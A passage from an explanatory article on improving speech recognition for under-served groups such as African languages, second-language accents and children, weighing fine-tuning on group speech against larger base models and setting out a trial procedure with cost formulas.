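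The Kinyarwanda recordings were easy, with one speaker at a time and little background noise, and the test recordings came from the same source. Akera and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on about 270 hours of Kikuyu, a related language of Kenya. Average error was 30.3%, about three times the error after training on 200 hours of Kinyarwanda. They sorted the 2,187 worst Kikuyu results by likely cause and attributed 38.6% to unclear reference transcripts. One criterion for an unclear transcript was a very short reference with a high error rate, so this category probably includes some ordinary recognition mistakes. Nearly half of the worst results fitted none of their categories.

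Fine-tuning also reduces error in other languages, but the size of the improvement varies. *WAXAL* (2026) describes 192 fine-tuned models, covering three base models and 19 African languages, with at least three runs for each combination to measure chance variation. Fine-tuning reduced error consistently. However, Nahabwe and colleagues found that some languages, including Akan and Ewe, levelled off early and improved little even after 100 hours. Fifty hours is therefore a reasonable first target but may not be enough for every language.

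### Fine-tuning for accents

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error in training, which can leave a rare accent behind. One alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}=\max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_g$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average training loss for accent group $g$. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* combines this objective with the ordinary one and adds two smaller terms, one that penalises overconfident predictions and one that favours patterns that hold across groups. The paper fine-tunes five sizes of Whisper on EdAcc, a 40-hour collection of English conversations, and measures error for 26 accents. In the table, average error counts every accent equally, and the absolute gap is the difference in error between the worst- and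 best-served accents.

| Whisper model | Error, untuned (%) | Error, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Error, combined objective (%) | Gap, ordinary (points) | Gap, combined (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 96.0 | 48.9 | 41.0 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| base | 65.5 | 38.7 | 33.7 | 47.9 | 59.8 |
| small | 67.8 | 32.9 | 30.3 | 39.4 | 45.1 |
| medium | 61.1 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| large | 58.3 | 26.7 | 24.1 | 30.1 | 30.8 |

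The paper reports that the methods' results converge as models grow, and suggests that size itself eases some of the trade-offs in fairness. In the table, the combined objective's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning did shrink, from 7.9 points with the tiny model to 2.6 with the large one, or from 16% to 10% as a share of the errors. But the researchers also tried each fairness method separately, and the gap between the best and worst of all the methods narrowed only slightly, from 16.8 points to 14.2.

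The combined objective was meant to make recognition fairer, but it reduced the gap between accents only for the medium model and increased it for the other four. Its main benefit was a lower average error. Ordinary fine-tuning was far better at narrowing the gap, cutting it from 114 points to 30 for the large model. A gap of 114 points means that at least one accent had an error rate of 114% or more before fine-tuning, so much of the improvement may have come from stopping hallucination rather than learning the accents.

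In an earlier study at Amazon, *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler remedy on a voice assistant in public use. They had no demographic information about individual users, so they selected 431 US postcodes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census group, which they did not name. Speech from these areas made up 0.8% of the training data. They raised its share to 9% by adding recordings that a stronger recogniser had transcribed automatically.

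Adding recordings from the under-served areas lowered error there by 5% and raised it elsewhere by 1.6%, which reduced the ratio between them from 1.56 to 1.46. Giving the model a label for the kind of area each recording came from worked better, reducing the ratio to 1.39, and doing both gave no further improvement. Dheram and colleagues suspect that postcodes are too crude a label. A classifier they trained to recognise the group by sound assigned only 40% of the added recordings to it. The base model had 39 million parameters, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they show that extra data from roughly the right place may achieve little.

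### The case for a larger starting model

Defenders of scale can fairly reply that fine-tuning starts from a general model trained on a huge amount of other people's speech, and that the quality of that model determines how good the result is. Without it, a few hours of a group's speech are nearly useless. The evidence comes from Ying and colleagues, who trained recognisers from scratch on each collection of children's speech and fine-tuned three sizes of Whisper on the same recordings. The first row gives the lowest error any of their from-scratch designs reached using plain audio features.

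| Starting point | MyST, 179 hours (%) | OGI spontaneous, 31 hours (%) | CMU Kids, 9 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 12.7 | 59.3 | 41.6 |
| Whisper tiny | 11.6 | 19.1 | 9.6 |
| Whisper base | 10.4 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| Whisper small | 9.3 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

A recogniser trained from scratch on most of MyST's 179 hours of children's speech did about as well as untuned Whisper large-v2. Training from scratch on 9 or 31 hours gave very poor results. The size of the starting model also mattered more when the group's speech was scarcer. Whisper small made 20% fewer errors than tiny on MyST, 39% fewer on OGI and 48% fewer on CMU Kids. The collections differ in more than their hours, so this pattern is only suggestive, and the Jamaican Patois results pointed the other way.

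Larger models can also apply what they learn to new recordings. In Attia and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on both collections cut the small model's error on spontaneous CSLU speech by 15% and the medium model's by 48%, although neither had trained on that kind of speech. After ordinary fine-tuning, the large model made 45% fewer errors on EdAcc than the tiny one.

The starting model's quality does matter, but size is only one part of quality, and its benefit often disappears after fine-tuning. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller of their two Parakeet models on MyST, its error fell by 40%, to 8.95%. Nearly doubling the model's size reduced error by only 1% more. Lathouwers and colleagues found a similarly small difference on quiet Dutch speech, where the fine-tuned medium model reached 5.54% error and the large model 5.46%. On the noisy Dutch recordings, the fine-tuned large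 model's error was eight percentage points higher than the medium model's and slightly higher than before fine-tuning.

*Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) reports that fine-tuning removed 55% of errors for Whisper tiny, 49% for base and 36% for small, but made large models worse. The paper attributes the worse results to insufficient data. However, eight hours of data were enough to improve Whisper large on quiet Dutch speech, so the amount needed must depend on the training settings and the recordings as well as the model.

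Developers build better general models for everyone, so a group usually benefits from them without doing anything, whereas someone usually has to set out to record the group's speech. Those recordings remain useful when the base model changes. Watanabe used the same recordings for Parakeet and Qwen3, and could use them again for whatever replaces Qwen3.

### Limits on collecting speech

Collecting more speech may be impossible or unacceptable, even if it would work well. Children's recordings are the most restricted. *Horton hears a word* (2026), the summary of a SciPy conference talk by Katie Wetstone of DrivenData, explains that privacy concerns complicate both collecting and sharing them. A voice can identify a child even without a name. Checking for bias requires details such as age and ethnicity, but collecting those details increases the risk to privacy. Developers also have to decide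 whether they can safely release a model trained on recordings they can't publish.

DrivenData chose to keep some recordings private and release the models. It planned to retrain the winning solutions on sensitive data that competitors never saw. Competitors could request other recordings. For those held by TalkBank, an archive of recorded conversation, they had to create an account, apply and wait a few days for approval, according to TalkBank's *Child Speech Challenge*. The rules also allowed outside data, but the winners used almost none, which Flasterstein and colleagues take as a sign that little good transcribed child speech exists. They recommend collecting new data mainly from the speakers for whom models work worst, including younger children, speakers of certain dialects and children in noisy rooms.

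Small communities face a harder limit because they may have very few speakers. All the Hupa recordings came from one elder, so doubling the hours may not be possible and would not add new voices at the same rate. People who can transcribe the speech may also be scarce. At Amazon, three people transcribed each recording independently. All three disagreed on 26% of the recordings from the under-served areas and on 17% of the rest. Dheram and colleagues suggest that transcribers, like recognisers, may have had too little exposure to this speech. Money for recording is partly wasted if the transcripts are unreliable, so a project should recruit transcribers from the community where it can.

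### A procedure for deciding

The evidence favours trying both options on a small scale before paying for either. The trial needs a test set of speech from the group that shares no speakers with the training data, and it has four steps.

1. Test several sizes of one model family as released, and fit a curve to the error rates. If the curve has already flattened, as it did for children's speech at around 1 billion parameters, the next size up is a poor bet.
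2. Fine-tune an affordable model on a small sample of the group's speech, using at least three amounts, such as 5, 10 and 20 hours. One amount can't give a slope, and the Kinyarwanda result shows how misleading a single hour can be. Fine-tune a second size on the same sample to see whether size still helps afterwards.
3. Compare the slopes and the costs. A model costs more to run for as long as anyone uses it, while a recording costs money once.
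4. Test the fine-tuned model on everyone else who will use it, and on other kinds of recording from the same group.

For the third step, suppose error is now $E$ and the target is $E^*$. The model would have to grow by a factor $k_N$, or the speech by a factor $k_D$:

$$k_N=\left(\frac{E}{E^*}\right)^{1/\alpha},\qquad k_D=\left(\frac{E}{E^*}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Both exponents should come from fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can change how much size helps. For example, a model might have an error rate of 12.5% after fine-tuning on 50 hours of speech, with a target of 10%. If $\beta$ is 0.17, as in Kinyarwanda, reaching the target would take 3.7 times as much speech, or about 185 hours. Alternatively, it would take a model 6.4 times as large if $\alpha$ is 0.12, the exponent for Ying and colleagues' three fine-tuned Whisper models on MyST.

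If recording and transcribing an hour costs $100, the extra speech costs $13,500. If the present model costs $500 a month to run and the cost rises in proportion to size, the larger one adds $2,700 a month, so the speech is the cheaper choice after five months. These prices are invented. The larger model could easily be cheaper for a very small service or a language whose transcribers are hard to find. The formulas assume no error floor, so they are safest for targets within one or two doublings.

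The accuracy of an error forecast depends on the test set. ZFTurbo, in *Qwen3 ASR Children Words*, describes a competition entry with an error rate of 10.1% on its developer's own validation recordings and 20.4% on the hidden test. Another team, working on the phonetic track, put all of each child's recordings in either the training set or the validation set. Its validation scores closely tracked the official ones from one model to the next, but were still too optimistic. A validation set built that way is good enough for choosing between two options, but estimating the final error rate requires recordings from the place where people will use the system.

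The fourth step should report every group's error before and after fine-tuning, along with the absolute gap and the ratio. If another group loses accuracy, adding some of its speech to the fine-tuning mix may restore it, as scripted speech did for Kid-Whisper. Another remedy is to fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, which the software can switch off for other speakers. That protects them completely, provided the speaker's group is known, as it is in a reading app for six-year-olds but usually isn't on a public telephone line.
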